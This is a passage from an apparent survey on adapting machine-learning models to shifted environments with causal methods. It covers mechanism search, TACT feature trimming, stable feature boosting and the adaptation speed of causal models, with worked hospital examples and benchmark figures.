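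Something similar could happen if two hospitals used the same rule for admitting patients to intensive care, but one applied it to the oxygen reading on arrival and the other to the lowest reading overnight.

If someone knows which inputs changed places, no target labels are needed. Otherwise, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim build a model for every possible choice and order of inputs and keep the one that performs best on labelled target cases. In the digit example there are at most 98 models. If the digits are independent, a wrong model will usually match a label about one time in ten, while the right one matches nine times in ten, so a handful of labels should usually identify the right model. Learning the rule from target cases alone would mean learning the answer for each of the 100 pairs of digits separately.

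They extend this to labels that result from several mechanisms in sequence, such as the greatest common divisor of two digits. None of the source mechanisms computes it, but the source data show how to find the larger of two numbers, the smaller, and their difference. Euclid's method uses only these steps. For 9 and 6, the difference is 3. The difference between 6 and 3 is also 3, and the difference between 3 and 3 is 0, so the answer is 3.

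Adaptation is fast if a short sequence of source mechanisms produces the target label. If the sequence has L steps, searching for it without knowing the structure adds an error of up to about

√(L³ × log L / n)

so doubling the length takes more than eight times as many labels. By this measure, adaptation is slow once L exceeds roughly the cube root of n, which is 10 steps for 1,000 labels. What counts as short depends on which mechanisms the source contains. For numbers below 1,000, the construction takes about 3,000 steps with subtraction but only about 30 if the source also shows how to calculate remainders. Adaptation is also slow if the target uses a mechanism that the source lacks, because that part has to be learned from target labels alone.

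Experiments with random sequences of arithmetic operations support this. When the labelled examples included the results of four intermediate steps, the search needed about 5 of them to match a method given the true structure. For shorter targets with no intermediate steps, it needed about 15. When the last operation was missing from the source, the search only matched training on target examples alone. On the greatest common divisor of two digits, the search matched the method given the true structure after about 20 examples, while a model trained only on target examples still had a log-loss 0.13 higher after 1,000.

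These conditions are favourable because the variables take few values, no unrecorded factor affects more than one of them, and every combination of values can occur. The number of structures to search also grows very quickly with the length of the sequence. A neural network that uses gradient steps instead of the search avoids this problem, but its log-loss was usually 0.1 to 0.3 higher.

Environments can also differ in which variables they record. Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023), in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, imagine one laboratory that records lifestyle, a blood test and a disease, and another that records the same blood test and genetic data but not the disease. Although the first laboratory has no genetic data, its prediction errors can contain clues about how the genes affect the disease. For example, if the severity of the disease is the blood value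 multiplied by a genetic score, the errors will be three times as large for patients with a blood value of 3 as for those with a value of 1. Guo and colleagues prove that such clues can identify the missing relation under certain assumptions, one being that the causes are independent. They present the method as a proof of concept that is not ready for real data.

### Removing what should not matter

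Without any labels, a hospital can still use knowledge of what should not affect the diagnosis. If changing the tint of a scan changes a network's features, then part of what those features represent is tint. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, use this to remove such parts while the network is in use. Their method, TACT, works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the input that change only what should not matter, such as the colour of the stain on a tissue slide.
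2. Run all the copies through the network and find the directions in which their feature vectors vary most, using principal component analysis.
3. Subtract the part of the original feature vector that lies along those directions. Do the same to the last layer's weight vector for each class.
4. Average the trimmed weight vectors over all the inputs so far, and choose the class whose average gives the highest score with the trimmed features.

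Suppose a network has two features, cloudiness and tint, and a scan from a new machine has the values (1, 3). The weight vectors are (2, −1) for pneumonia and (0, 1) for healthy, so pneumonia scores 2 − 3 = −1, healthy scores 3, and the network classifies the patient as healthy. Copies of the scan with different tints differ only in the second feature. Trimming removes that feature everywhere, which leaves scores of 2 for pneumonia and 0 for healthy, so the network now classifies the patient as having pneumonia.

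The result depends on choosing the right alterations. If the copies also varied in sharpness, and blurring made lungs look cloudier, the main direction might be (0.6, 0.8). Trimming along it would give scores of −2.2 for pneumonia and 0.6 for healthy, so the mistake would remain.

Liu and colleagues assume that the factors that determine the label keep the same distribution and the same relation to the label, and that only other factors change. This rules out a change in the prevalence or definition of the disease. Trimming also works best if the network represents the two kinds of factor along perpendicular directions, which ordinary training does not ensure. Liu and colleagues prove that trimming corrects a mistake if the removed directions favour the wrong class and had outweighed the remaining directions, which favour the right class. This is close to a restatement of what the method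 does, and checking these conditions requires the label.

They tested TACT on five datasets. The table reports macro F1 for bird calls, worst-group accuracy for comments, and accuracy for the rest, all as percentages. The rival figure for each dataset is from the competing method that did best on it. The last column is for a version of TACT that also updates the network by gradient steps, using TACT's predictions as labels.

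| Test | Unadapted | Best rival without gradients | TACT | Best rival with gradients | TACT with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird calls from new places | 22.7 | 27.0 | 31.1 | 27.4 | 31.3 |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 62.3 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 83.0 | 83.7 |
| Toxic comments | 55.4 | 56.4 | 71.8 | 56.6 | 72.0 |
| Drawings and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 41.8 | 41.8 | 43.6 | 48.8 | 48.8 |
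| Newer photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.4 |

TACT gained by far the most on comments, where the researchers knew exactly what the network was getting wrong. The network associated toxicity with mentions of certain groups, so they made copies of the comments with added short sentences that mention such groups. On the two ImageNet collections, they didn't know the source of the shift and used general-purpose alterations, and TACT gained less than two points.

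The results are probably optimistic for every method in the table, because Liu and colleagues chose each method's settings by how well they did on the test data. A hospital without labels can't do that, and the number of directions to remove affects the results. TACT also takes a lot of computation, because it generally needed 128 or more copies of each input, and every copy has to go through the network.

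### Relearning what an unstable feature means

Trimming discards a feature even if it would be useful in the new environment. A sensor that reads differently at hospital B still carries information about the patient, which a classifier could use if it learned what the readings now mean. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows how to learn this from unlabelled inputs, using a method called stable feature boosting. The method makes predictions from the features whose relation to the label has not changed, then uses those predictions as rough labels to relearn how the other features relate to the label.

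In a hypothetical chest clinic, half the patients have pneumonia. A blood test is a stable predictor of the disease. Half the patients test positive, and 80% of them have pneumonia, compared with 20% of those who test negative. The clinic also has a new oxygen sensor, but nobody knows what a low reading means. In fact, 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it get a low reading, so a patient with a low reading has a 90% probability of pneumonia.

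The clinic can average the blood test's predictions over all the patients with low readings. The average is 64%, which is too close to 50% because the blood test makes mistakes. The correction is

P(ill | reading) = (r + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

where r is that average. If the software draws a provisional label for each patient at random, using the probability from the blood test, ε₁ is the share of ill patients it labels ill and ε₀ is the share of healthy patients it labels healthy. The clinic can calculate both without diagnoses. Out of 100 patients, the probabilities add up to 50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 50 and their squares to 34, so ε₁ is 34/50 = 0.68, and ε₀ is the same here. The formula gives (0.644 + 0.68 − 1) / 0.36 = 0.9, which is correct.

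The software then combines the two sources of evidence by multiplying their odds and dividing by the overall odds of illness. For a patient with a negative blood test and a low reading, the odds are 0.25 × 9 / 1 = 2.25, or a 69% probability of pneumonia, compared with 20% from the blood test alone.

All this relies on conditional independence, which means that among patients with the same diagnosis, the blood test and the oxygen reading carry no information about each other. If this assumption fails, the blood test's mistakes don't average out. In the extreme case, the second input is a copy of the blood test. The average prediction for patients with a positive copy is 80%, the formula gives 133%, and the software cuts this to 100%. Patients whose true risk is 80% would therefore be diagnosed with certainty. The assumption also fails, less obviously, if severe pneumonia affects both measurements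 more than mild pneumonia does.

The stable predictions must also be well calibrated and informative enough about the label. In the pneumonia example, age is a stable predictor when only the sensor changes, and according to the diagram, age and reading are independent given the diagnosis. Hospital B could therefore in principle use age to relearn how to interpret the new sensor. But the average risk predicted from age is 10.2% for patients with low readings and 9.8% for the rest, while their true risks are 18% and 3.6%. The formula multiplies any error in these averages by 36. Hospital B would need about 2,700 patients with low readings just to reduce the standard error of the estimated risk to 3.6 percentage points.

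*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reports experiments on handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label differently in each environment. The stable predictor, which relied on shape, was 70.6% accurate. Relearning how colour relates to the label raised this to 88.1%, compared with 89.9% for a model trained on labelled data from the new environment. On an artificial dataset that violated the independence assumption, the method still raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%, possibly because the violation was weak in the new environment.

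The gains were smaller, between two and three points, on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. On the tumour slides of Camelyon17, all methods did about equally well after proper tuning. The evidence for the method is therefore strongest where stable and unstable features separate cleanly, as they do when the researchers have added the colours themselves.

### Whether causal models learn a change faster

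Causal structure might also help a model that keeps training on new data. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a model adapts faster if its parts follow the causal direction, because a change in one mechanism then affects only one part.

A model with only two variables, pneumonia and the oxygen reading, can store P(pneumonia) and P(reading | pneumonia). An outbreak that raises the prevalence from 10% to 30% then changes one number. If the model instead stores P(reading) and P(pneumonia | reading), the same outbreak changes all three of its numbers: the share of low readings rises from 17% to 31%, the risk after a low reading from 47% to 77%, and the risk after a normal reading from 2.4% to 8.7%.

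The gap widens for variables with more values. If the cause and the effect each have N possible values, a change in how common each value of the cause is alters N − 1 numbers in the causal model and N² − 1 in the reversed one. With 10 values, that is 9 against 99. Bengio and colleagues simulated this case 10,000 times, and the causal model adapted faster. The difference was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples, and eventually both models fitted equally well. They hoped to discover which of two variables is the cause by seeing which model adapts faster.

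Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found that counting parameters does not sufficiently explain why causal models adapt faster. The standard guarantees for gradient descent depend on the squared distance between the old parameters and the best new ones, and usually not on how many parameters have to change. When the cause changes, the causal model should still adapt faster, because if both variables have K possible values, the squared distance is at least K times as large for the reversed model.

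The causal model does not reliably adapt faster when the change is in the effect. Le Priol and colleagues studied the case where the effect stops depending on the cause, as when a broken sensor gives random readings. The causal model's whole table of P(reading | pneumonia) then has to be relearned, and so does the reversed model's table of P(pneumonia | reading). Which model has to change more depends on the old and new distributions. In simulations with 20 values per variable, the reversed model was clearly faster under one way of generating random distributions, and neither was consistently faster under another. In the first setting, the causal model had a larger advantage after changes in the cause, so it was still faster overall across an equal mix of both kinds of change. For continuous variables with linear relations, the causal model was slightly faster after a change in the cause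 and no faster after a change in the effect.

*Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) adds a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, to the analysis. If only the distribution of that attribute changes, the causal and reversed models adapt equally fast. For other changes, their relative speed again depends on which variable changed.

These studies measure how quickly a model fits the joint distribution of all the variables, not how quickly its diagnoses improve. The advantage is also clearest in cases that have simpler remedies. If hospital B knows that an outbreak has changed only the prevalence, it can use the label-shift correction to estimate the new prevalence from unlabelled patients, without waiting for a model to adapt by gradient steps.
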